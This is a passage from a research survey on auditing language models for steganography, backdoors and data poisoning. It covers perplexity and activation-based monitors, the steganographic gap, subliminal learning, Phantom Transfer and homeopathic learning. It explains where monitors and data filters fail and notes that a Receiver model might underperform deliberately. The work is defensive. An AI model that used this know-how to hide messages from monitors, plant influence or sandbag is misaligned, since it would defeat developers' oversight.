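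A monitor might detect hidden content by comparing it with a model's output, but the same content can pass as human writing because human writing varies so much. In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), Norelli and Bronstein used Llama 3 to calculate the probability of each of 1,000 Reddit posts on many subjects, cut to 85 tokens. They then hid each of three posts in 100 new texts. The probabilities of all the new texts fell within the wide range for real posts, while those of random words fell outside it.

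On average, though, the new texts were less probable than the posts they concealed. Someone with both versions could usually identify the original by choosing the more probable one, but a monitor rarely has both versions.

Norelli and Bronstein explain the difference with the phrase "Gaius Julius", which almost always continues with "Caesar", a token Llama 3 gives a probability above 95%. Their hiding method takes the model's first choice only as often as the concealed text does, which was about 40% of the time in a magazine article they examined. If the method takes a 95% choice only 40% of the time, each such position provides about 1.65 bits of evidence on average. Small changes are easy to notice at these positions, as they are in the clear sky of a photograph. A provably secure method would write "Caesar" as often as the model normally does.

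### Looking for text that is too complex

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, proposes looking for an increase in complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a text x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Suppose a model rewrites a text M₁ as M₂, keeping the meaning but adding a hidden payload P. Shportko's bound is

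K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n),

where n is the combined length of the two texts and the last term is a small correction. The argument is that M₂ contains enough information to recover both M₁ and P. If the payload has nothing to do with the original text, a description of both needs about K(M₁) + K(P) bits.

The argument is weak where it claims that M₁ can be recovered from M₂. A paraphrase normally discards the original wording, so many different originals could lead to the same M₂. Shportko derives recovery from a definition of equal meaning under which M₂ determines M₁, apart from a constant amount of information. By the same reasoning, M₁ would determine M₂ and therefore the payload, which contradicts the assumption that the payload is independent of M₁. The bound does hold for methods that let the recipient recover both the exact original and the payload.

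For other methods, we can say only that M₂ must be at least roughly as complex as the payload. Ordinary text can easily meet this condition. An 800-token answer with an entropy of 1.6 bits per token contains about 1,280 unpredictable bits, whether they come from chance or from an encrypted message.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko uses a substitute based on perplexity. A text's perplexity is 2 to the power of its average −log₂ p per token, so it is high when a model predicts the text poorly. The Binoculars score, which other researchers designed to detect machine-written text, divides the logarithm of a text's perplexity by a similar quantity that compares the predictions of two related models. Shportko expected hidden content to raise this score.

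The test used 300 passages of one to six sentences from the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence to evoke one of eight colours without naming it, which hides 3 bits per sentence. A model identified the right colour 95.7% of the time, but only 54.8% of the time after another model paraphrased the passages. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The average Binoculars score was 1.649 for the passages with hidden colours and 1.338 for their paraphrases. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a million (paired t-test, t = 5.11).

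This comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the hidden colours. Paraphrasing by a model may make text more predictable even when nothing is hidden in it, and the paraphrases here still carried part of the message. Comparing them with ordinary rewrites of the same passages would separate the two effects.

Even a real average difference may be useless for judging single texts. The t statistic is √n times the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A t of 5.11 with 300 pairs therefore means that the average shift was only 0.30 standard deviations, and 37% of the pairs did not shift in the predicted direction. A shift of this size would give t = 1.6 with 30 pairs, which is not significant, and t = 51 with 30,000 pairs, but single texts would be equally hard to judge in both cases.

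A monitor usually has no paraphrase for comparison and must classify each text from its score alone. The two averages differ by about 0.31 standard deviations of the individual scores. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the AUROC would be 0.59, and a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% would detect about 2% of the texts with hidden content. The real scores do not follow bell curves, and one reached 14.6, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

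Judging many texts from one source together would help. Under the same assumptions, averaging the scores of 100 texts would identify about three-quarters of the sources that hide something in every text. But this requires knowing the source's normal average precisely. If ordinary writers differ by 0.3 standard deviations, a high average may reflect only the writer's style.

### The steganographic gap

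A reference distribution is even harder to find for the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) that collecting clean examples is circular, because the defender would first have to know which examples contain hidden content. Normal reasoning also varies widely between models and training methods, and odd wording may be a harmless result of training.

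Anwar and colleagues therefore ask what different readers can do with a text. The Receiver is a model that may be able to decode hidden content. The Sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt an auditing task with known answers, first without the text Z and then with it. For each reader, the usable information in Z is the improvement in the best result the reader can achieve:

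I(Z) = (best expected score with Z) − (best expected score without Z).

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver(Z) − I_sentinel(Z).

Dividing Δ by I_receiver gives the normalised gap, the share of the Receiver's benefit that the Sentinel cannot obtain. Suppose both models answer 50% of questions correctly without the text, and with it the Receiver answers 90% correctly and the Sentinel 60%. Their improvements are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

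In principle, this can expose even perfectly secure steganography, because it does not depend on a difference between P and Q. It is most sensitive to hidden content that affects decisions, so a single hidden bit that settles an answer can produce a large gap, while a long message that does not help with the task produces none.

Since current models have only limited ability to hide information, Anwar and colleagues created the hidden content artificially. In one experiment, the Receiver read plain reasoning while the Sentinel read the same reasoning with a varying share of the words in a simple cipher. When the two were the same model, the normalised gap rose from 0 with no words in cipher to 1 with every word in cipher.

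In another experiment, they trained models to use codewords while keeping track of a series of coin flips. Reading the models' reasoning improved the Receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that knew none of the codewords improved by only about 4 points, giving a normalised gap of 0.92. A Sentinel that knew half the codewords improved by 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. When the Receiver and Sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero.

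The result also depended on the auditing task. When the cipher changed letters but left numbers alone, the Sentinel could still use the reasoning to answer mathematics questions, so the gap was close to zero. The gap was much larger for the same texts when the task was to detect remarks about being tested, which the researchers had inserted as words.

A text can hide information from a human reader even when the gap is zero. In a further experiment, a model summarised loan applications in a positive or negative tone that depended on the applicant's nationality. An untrained Sentinel predicted 88% of the loan decisions correctly from the tone, as did the Receiver. The summaries were not steganographic under this definition, because any capable model could decode them.

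To use the method, a defender must give the same text to both models and score their responses safely. The hidden content must also affect the task soon enough to be measured. For example, the method would miss traits passed on through training data if they appeared only after another model had trained on the text.

The defender also has to get the best performance from both models. If the Sentinel underperforms, the gap is too large and harmless text looks suspicious, while a Receiver that underperforms, perhaps deliberately, makes the gap too small. A positive gap may also arise only because the Sentinel is less capable, so Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels.

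Even models that know the code can perform below their best. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026), models tried to hide messages in 7,200 texts, and other runs of the same models, given the same instructions, tried to decode them. A simple program could reconstruct 168 messages that the models missed. On one set of 158 texts with recoverable messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash decoded 157, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. On another set of 72 messages, more explicit instructions raised the number Claude Haiku decoded from 5 to 57. A model's failure to decode a text is therefore poor evidence that the text contains no hidden message.

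### Anomalies in a model's internal activations

A defender who can run the model may also look at its activations, the values it computes internally. Defenders hope that unusual behaviour has an unusual internal cause, even when the output looks normal.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models with planted quirks. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned the background from easy questions with four names from Alice's group. The detectors then had to separate normal from quirky answers on harder questions with other names.

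The table shows the AUROC on some of the tasks, averaged over many detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 (quirk not learned) |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 (quirk not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 (quirk not learned) |
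| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama's scores were between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks but close to chance on all the others. On three of the others, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little to detect. It had learned the quirk on populations and sentiment, but the detectors still failed on average.

The reference sample sometimes represented the background poorly. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector trained on the easy examples could flag every hard question as unusual, whether or not the model answered normally. The city population examples had a similar imbalance, yet detection worked well on them for Mistral, so the imbalance cannot explain every failure.

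An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Detection was easier on most tasks than it was with more names, probably because any prompt without "Alice" stood out. Only one task became easier with more names. This fits the idea that a varied background hides anomalies, but the added names also removed a shortcut that a real defender might never have had.

Johnston and colleagues also divided the squared distance between the centres of the normal and quirky activations by their total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The choice of detector mattered less. Different activation-based scores succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so a defender gains little by running several of them.

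Access to unlabelled examples from the test set improved detection. Hayase and colleagues' quantum entropy score, which can use such examples, had an average AUROC of 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Mahalanobis distance, using only the reference sample, gave 0.82 and 0.74. If both classes' scores were normally distributed with equal variance, even an AUROC of 0.82 would mean a true-positive rate of only about 15% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

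### Hidden channels in fine-tuned models

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, studied models that an attacker had fine-tuned to leak secrets from their prompts through the choice of words in their answers. Any fine-tuning changes a model's output, so a monitor that finds a difference from the original model cannot tell from that alone whether the model is leaking secrets, just as a radio warden who does not know the noise level cannot tell whether the power it measures includes a hidden signal.

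Westphal and colleagues argue that an attacker could hide 10 bits per token within the normal range of such differences. Their numerical example is too favourable to the attacker because it assumes that the model's second most likely token always belongs to the required group, even though carrying 10 bits per token means dividing the tokens into 1,024 groups. Their experiments are better evidence. With one hidden bit per token, perplexity and KL divergence usually stayed within the range typical of heavy fine-tuning, although one model's writing became noticeably worse.

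Activations separated the models more clearly. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the hidden bits from the activations. In the last layer, the probes were usually right 95% to 100% of the time for the fine-tuned models and about 60% for the original ones, though one hiding scheme was an exception. When the attacker mixed ordinary training examples with the malicious ones, accuracy was still at least 96% in 15 of 16 cases.

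These probes require knowledge of how the model turns a secret into bits, so they are oracle detectors. A second kind of probe needs only prompts with known secrets, and tests whether those secrets can be recovered directly. It also recovered more information from the fine-tuned models than from the originals, though the difference was smaller. Both need the original model for comparison, because an ordinary model also represents the contents of its prompt. Both also test for particular secrets, so they could miss a model that leaks something else.

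## Auditing training data for planted influence

Before training begins, a developer can look for planted content only in the data. Such content is hardest to find when the attacker wants to shift a model's opinions, because the planted examples may need no trigger or false labels. Filters have missed nearly all such examples in tests, and their effect on the model depends heavily on the ordinary data around them.

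### Three checks before training

*Insider Training*, a 2025 study by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues from the London research programme LASR Labs, tested three ways to audit the data used to fine-tune a language model.

The simplest filter compares word frequencies. For each word, the auditor divides its frequency in the suspect data by its frequency in a reference sample, adding a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a word makes up 80 of every million words in the suspect data and 10 of every million in the reference sample, the ratio is about 8. The filter removes every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the filter on another clean dataset and chooses the lowest value that removes at most a target share of it, such as 5%.

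A second check compares neighbours. A network converts each example into a vector, and the filter computes

score = (similarity to the k-th nearest neighbour in the suspect data) − (similarity to the k-th nearest neighbour in the reference sample).

An example scores highly if the suspect data contains similar examples but the reference sample doesn't. Draganov and colleagues set k to 3% of the size of each dataset, so the check misses small planted groups. Among 500 examples, k is 15, so a planted example needs at least 15 others like it to score highly. In a corpus of a million, k is 30,000, and 250 planted documents would barely affect one another's scores.

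In the third check, a language model reads up to 1,000 random examples, lists suspicious themes, and then judges every example against that list. This check is also better at finding large planted groups than small ones. If 250 documents in a million are planted, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none of them 78% of the time.

The word-frequency and neighbour checks both depend on the reference data. Draganov and colleagues used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, as the reference sample and set the thresholds on Dolly, a similar collection. They then ran both filters on a clean dataset of harmful requests, which developers use to teach models to refuse:

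| Target false-positive rate | Actual rate, neighbour comparison | Actual rate, word frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 77.6% |

The word filter's jump from 11.2% to 77.6% probably came from a few words that are common in harmful requests but rare in Alpaca. Once such a word crosses the threshold, the filter removes every example that contains it. The filter may therefore flag many examples only because the dataset has a different purpose from the reference sample.

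### Subliminal learning

Some planted content gives these checks very little to find. Cloud et al. (2025) described subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) explains the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but in some cases it names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

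One hypothesis is that a model cannot make one token more probable without also changing the probabilities of some unrelated tokens. Instructing the teacher model to love cats would then slightly change which numbers it writes, and training the student model on those numbers would make it more likely to write "cat".

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers when the prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 13% with no prompt.

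Clarke and colleagues found less dependence on the training method. Their students learned to answer in German at every LoRA size tested and when all parameters were trained, although further training usually removed the effect in the full-parameter case. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in every task it tested, but the strength of the effect varied widely. When the training data were summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did.

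Removing suspicious content does not reliably stop the transfer. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases written by a model with a favourite animal. When that animal was the dolphin, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points if the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points if it contradicted the preference. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) excluded a standard list of 403 offensive terms from what the student learned. Five of those terms still became 1,000 to 100,000 times more probable, because related words outside the list carried the signal.

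Results for more elaborate defences conflict. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, does not reliably filter out subliminal learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* presents a method that identifies and prevents subliminal learning without harming task performance, but its experiments cover only animal preferences.

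### Phantom Transfer

Lists of random numbers would be unusual in most training sets. *Phantom Transfer* moved the attack from number lists into ordinary instruction data and made it work between different model families, which the original version mostly failed to do.

A teacher model gave concise answers to the questions in Alpaca while instructed to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns associated with the target, then used a language model to remove any answer with a detectable positive attitude towards it. The remaining answers looked like training data for a model that gives short answers. In the dataset favouring the UK, the answer to "Explain what an API is" was "A software intermediary."

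The researchers tested the word-frequency filter and the language-model judge in two versions. The basic versions knew nothing about the attack. The oracle word filter used as its reference the same teacher's answers without the instruction to favour the target, and the oracle judge received a description of the method, the target and examples of what to look for. The table shows the share of examples flagged:

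| Data | Version | Word frequency | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word | Basic | 100% | 100% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Oracle | 100% | 100% |
| Answers about Israeli dishes | Oracle | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Basic | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Oracle | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
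| Clean data | Basic | 3.6% | 7.8% |

On Phantom Transfer, the basic judge flagged clean data more often than planted data, so its flags were slightly misleading. In a separate test, a stronger judge given a description of the attack and its codebook removed all 1,035 examples that carried an encoded message and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones, so the failure on Phantom Transfer was not a general inability to recognise hidden content.

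The flagged examples suggest why filtering achieved so little. The word filter flagged features such as code formatting. In the UK dataset, the oracle judge removed a party checklist that mentioned "bin liners" and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love, how dreadful". Both sound British, but such examples were a small part of the data, and the rest was enough to influence the student.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked each student 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. The table averages the results over four student models and four targets, with Gemma 3 as the teacher:

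| Treatment of the planted data | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 56% |
| Basic word-frequency filter | 52% |
| Oracle word-frequency filter | 53% |
| Basic judge | 53% |
| Oracle judge | 48% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer by another model | 36% |

Students trained on clean answers from the same teacher named the target 0.25% of the time. The 5-point difference between the first two rows is probably chance, since random removal should not strengthen an attack. The results for the four filters differ from the first row by no more than that. Paraphrasing had a clearer effect, but much of the influence survived it, so the influence cannot depend entirely on exact wording.

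Four filters based on representations, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, also failed. With each filter applied, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the targets in 30% to 82% of its answers. The filters used representations from a public sentence-embedding network. This was a harder test for spectral filtering than the image experiments where it had succeeded, because those used representations from a model that had already learned the backdoor.

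The researchers even trained a classifier on thousands of examples from the attack itself. It sorted answers into five categories (clean, or planted for one of the four targets) and was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Removing every answer it did not classify as clean eliminated the preference for Stalin, but GPT-4.1 Mini still named the other targets 34% to 56% of the time.

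A classifier this weak might still reveal planting in a dataset as a whole. Suppose it flags 35% of clean answers and 40% of planted ones. A flag on a single answer is very weak evidence, but in a wholly planted set of 10,000 answers, the share flagged would be about 5 percentage points too high, ten times its normal fluctuation of about 0.5 points. The auditor would have to know the 35% rate accurately, which requires clean answers of the same kind from the same source. If only 1% of the answers were planted, the excess would be 0.05 points, well within the normal fluctuation.

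Questioning the finished model was more informative in simple cases. A language model judging the answers reported a problem in every evaluation of student models with a plain preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. These audits did substantially worse when the preference appeared only in response to a trigger.

### Which data carry the influence

The choice of training prompts had a large effect on how well the attack worked. A language model rated each Alpaca prompt by how many different good answers it allows, from one for a sum to many for "Tell me a story". After training on 5,000 planted answers favouring Catholicism, Gemma 3 named Catholicism in more than 50% of its answers when the training prompts were the most open-ended, but in less than 20% when they were of median open-endedness.

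This fits the link between the entropy of a model's output and how much can be hidden in it. If a question has only one acceptable answer, a teacher that loves Catholicism and one that does not will write the same thing. An open question lets the teacher's attitude affect the choice of subject, tone and words. Even so, planted answers to the most restrictive prompts still contributed to the attack. Adding them to answers to open-ended prompts made the attack significantly stronger than adding clean answers did.

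The experiment measured how well different kinds of prompts transmit the trait, but did not compare how often filters detect planted answers to each kind. An auditor with limited time has good reason to focus on open-ended material, where the influence is greatest, but we do not know whether planted answers are also harder to detect there. The comparison of prompts covers only one target and one student model.

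The strength of the attack also varied between public figures in ways that are hard to predict. With 10,000 planted examples for each of 30 figures, the largest student named Neil Armstrong 54 percentage points more often than before, Taylor Swift 6 points more often and Pablo Picasso no more often. Students tended to learn a preference more easily if they were already positive about the person, but this pattern was weak in the largest model.

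By default, every example in the Phantom Transfer datasets was planted. This is a realistic test for a developer who buys a dataset from a dishonest supplier or trains on the output of a compromised model, but it is very different from looking for a few planted items in a large corpus. When every example is planted, a filter that removes 5% of them leaves only planted examples, and a method that compares each item with the majority has no clean majority to use. In one version of the attack that used a trigger, half of the 50,000 examples were clean. The planted preference still survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing, but the planted half was far more than the fractions of a percent that matter for backdoors in pre-training data.

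### Common and rare targets

*Insider Training* tests the background's effect on detection more directly by comparing a common target with a rare one. Alpaca mentions the UK in 2.2% of its examples and turkeys (the birds) in 0.1%. If rarity exposes planted content, filters should find an attack in favour of turkeys more easily than one targeting the UK.

Draganov and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. The first was an early form of Phantom Transfer, with 10,000 short answers and no overt mention of the target. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores that a grader gives them. The grader secretly rewarded praise of the target, and 25% of the 500 prompts were planted to encourage the model to discuss it. The table shows true-positive rates:

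| Filter | Answers, turkeys | Answers, UK | Prompts, turkeys | Prompts, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% | 11% |
| Neighbour comparison | 16% | 7% | 68% | 6% |

With planted prompts, all three filters detected turkeys more often than the UK, with false-positive rates between 0% and 3%. With planted answers, the differences were small, and two of the three filters did better on the UK. This contrast makes sense because the answers had lost their overt references to the target, so how often Alpaca mentions turkeys can hardly matter.

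Prevalence may explain part of the large gap for prompts, but the experiment cannot show how much. In a map of the representations, the turkey prompts formed a tighter cluster than a set of UK prompts taken from Alpaca itself. A rare subject lowers a planted prompt's similarity to the reference sample, while a tight cluster raises its similarity to the other planted prompts. Both effects raise the score in the neighbour comparison. The experiment also used only two targets, with different prompts for each. A cleaner experiment would keep the planted prompts the same and change how often the background mentions their subject.

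Detection also depended on the choice of planted material. When half the prompts were existing Alpaca prompts that touch on the UK, the judge caught 23% of them but also flagged 16% of the clean prompts. The neighbour comparison caught 11% with no false positives.

Detecting planted content did not clearly protect against it. The reinforcement-learning attacks on the UK were usually weaker after filtering, but they were also weaker after 10% of the prompts were removed at random, so chance could explain the change. The filters did consistently better than random removal only for turkeys.

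### Homeopathic learning

An auditor might test a suspicious file by training a small model on it and looking for changes in behaviour. Clarke and colleagues show that this test can miss a working backdoor. They call the phenomenon homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-8B wrote 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the user name Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the instruction. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

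Neither extra training nor the amount of planted data explains the change. Training on the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many planted lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German answers. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest, at 59%, when 30% were planted, and absent when all or none were.

The German answers appeared only when the clean data resembled the planted data. They disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca. They also disappeared when the prompts contained no names, which removed the only feature that distinguished planted requests from clean ones.

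The phenomenon also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and planted 500 images with a white patch and the wrong label in its training data. The patch caused the intended error 10% of the time on digit classes that the attack had not mislabelled in training. That rate rose to 61% when the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the classes they had mislabelled.

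### Why clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two features, the task (here, a request for a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Every planted example contains both, so the student cannot learn from these examples which feature should lead to German.

Let t be the weight that the student gives to the task and g the weight that it gives to the trigger. There are n_p planted examples and n_c clean ones. The model amounts to choosing t and g to minimise

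n_p(1 − t − g)² + (a + q·n_c)t² + c·g².

The first term is the student's error on the planted examples, which is zero when t and g add up to 1. The second penalizes linking the trait to the task, because clean examples contain the task but not the trait. The number q measures how closely the clean task matches the planted one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent how strongly training tends to stay close to the original model. A request for numbers is a much larger part of the prompt than a name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change to the model, and a is much smaller than c.

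An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the strength of the trait in the answer is g. Solving for it gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 planted examples alone, g is 0.03, because attributing the trait to the task carries a smaller penalty. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples makes that penalty large, and g rises to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and g stays at 0.03. With only 50 planted examples, g is about 0.03 however much clean data there is. In the experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the student needed about 500 planted ones to learn the trait.

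The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the observed 72% is not evidence for the model. The model also does not explain why 50,000 planted lists, without any clean data, were enough for a different student, Gemma 3, or why the effect depended on the training algorithm. Clarke and colleagues treat the model as a simplified hypothesis.

The consequences for an auditor are the same whether or not the explanation is right. Testing the planted file alone finds no German, and the other file is clean. Even testing the complete training set finds nothing unless the questions include the trigger. A developer who combines a suspicious file with more examples of the same task may also be supplying the clean data that makes the attack work.

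A homogeneous background can therefore help an attacker even if it makes planted examples easier to detect. When thousands of clean examples are nearly identical, the student learns exactly which feature distinguishes the planted ones.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Studies disagree about how adding clean data affects an attack. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, almost regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. In *Phantom Transfer*, the share of planted examples mattered instead. With the share at 40%, 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data could make an attack stronger.

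Whether the planted behavior had a trigger may explain much of the disagreement. Souly and colleagues' backdoor had a trigger, so clean documents did not contradict what the poisoned documents taught about it. The preferences in the *Phantom Transfer* experiment had no trigger, and every clean answer taught the student to respond without the preference.

The regression model gives both patterns. If there is no trigger, only the weight on the task remains, and the best value is

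t = n_p / (n_p + a + q·n_c).

When a is small and the clean data match, this is close to the planted share. It is 0.40 for both of the *Phantom Transfer* mixtures. With a trigger and plentiful matching clean data, g approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of planted examples. None of the three studies tested this comparison, and they differ in many other ways. For example, Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, while the other two groups fine-tuned existing models.

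If the explanation is right, diluting a suspicious dataset with trusted data of the same kind should weaken a general bias but could preserve or strengthen a backdoor. Dilution requires a large supply of trusted data, but adding too much can also weaken a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that extremely large amounts of clean data weakened their backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one planted example.

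### Auditing a model when the training data are secret

Sometimes an auditor has the model but not its training data. Researchers have studied this problem mostly for benchmark contamination, in which test questions appear in the training data and inflate the model's score. Contamination is often accidental, but auditing for it poses the same difficulty as auditing for planted content, because both require comparing suspect data with a suitable background.

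In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) point out that researchers had tested the leading methods almost entirely on large, homogeneous corpora and on models with simple training histories. They applied three methods to 25 models, many of which had gone through several stages of training. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference tests whether a model was trained on a set of suspect texts by comparing how it responds to them and to similar texts that it has certainly not seen. Signs of memorisation in a single text are weak, so the method combines them over about 1,000 texts. It gave the right answer in 28 of 32 tests on models trained on a well-documented corpus, where the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources. In all four errors, it failed to detect training on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages and probably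 the most varied of the four sources tested. This is consistent with variety hiding a weak signal, but the sources also differ in other ways.

The method was less reliable on OLMo 2, a model with published training data. The auditors compared the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, with the test questions of the same benchmarks. All six tests wrongly indicated that OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty or style, and the method cannot distinguish such differences from memorisation.

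Post-Hoc Dataset Inference tries to avoid this problem by generating its own reference texts. But a generator trained on only 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, produced poor imitations. A classifier that did not use the audited model could tell real from generated text with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. The differences between the texts hid any sign of memorisation, and only 12 of 32 results were correct. With a generator trained on nearly the whole of each source, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and 23 results were correct.

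The third method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model another example from the same dataset makes it less confident. In the tests on the well-documented corpus, it reported contamination every time, whether or not the model had seen the particular texts. It can distinguish broad kinds of source, but not which parts of a single source the model has seen.

A negative result may also mean that the audit was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, describe the audited items with the same kind of mixture as a corpus with planted content. If a share α of the items was in the training data, an audit that compares average scores needs about

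m = (2.49 / (α·e))²

items to detect this 80% of the time at a false-positive rate of 5%. Here e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen ones. If e is 0.5 and 10% of the items were in the training data, the audit needs about 2,500 items. If 1% were, it needs about 250,000, far more than most benchmarks contain.

The formula is only a rough guide. The sample sizes it recommended failed in all nine cases that met the researchers' validity checks, mainly because it relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. Simulating the actual test gave more dependable, though conservative, estimates. Both approaches need examples the model has definitely seen and comparable ones it definitely hasn't, and an auditor may have neither if the training data is secret.

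## Predicting where a detector will be blind

A defender can find a detector's weak points before an attack. Using only clean data, the defender can calculate how much harm planted examples could do to some models and which triggers a model would learn most easily. To learn what the detector would miss, the defender can plant known content and count how much the detector finds.

### A limit on the worst damage

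*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates how much damage any attacker could do to a simple classifier protected by a filter. The attacker wants to raise the error rate on ordinary data, not to install a backdoor. The classifier multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds the results to get a total s, and assigns the item to class +1 or −1 according to the sign of s. Training minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where y is the item's labelled class. This loss is at least 1 for every misclassified item.

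The filter discards items that lie too far from the centre of their class, either in plain distance or along the line that joins the two centres. The attacker can add any items that the filter allows, up to a share ε of the clean data. Whatever the attacker adds, the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most about

(average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any allowed item),

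where θ can be any set of weights. Training chooses the weights with the lowest total loss on clean and planted items together, so this total cannot exceed the total for θ. The clean part cannot exceed the total either, because losses are never negative.

Suppose some set of weights has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any allowed item. If the attacker adds 3% planted data, no attack can push the error rate above about 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11, or 11%. If the filter let through items with a loss of 10, the limit would be 35%.

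An algorithm searches for the weights that give the lowest limit. It repeatedly finds the allowed item that the current weights fit worst, then adjusts the weights to fit it better. The items it collects form a candidate attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the limit permits, the limit is close to the true worst case. The damage nearly matched the limit on image data but fell well short of it on text, partly because a real document can contain each word only a whole number of times.

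Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which makes it an oracle detector. Even with 30% planted data, no attack they tried raised the error rate above 4% on two image collections, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish). The calculated limits on the error rate were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB, a collection of positive and negative reviews, 3% planted data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

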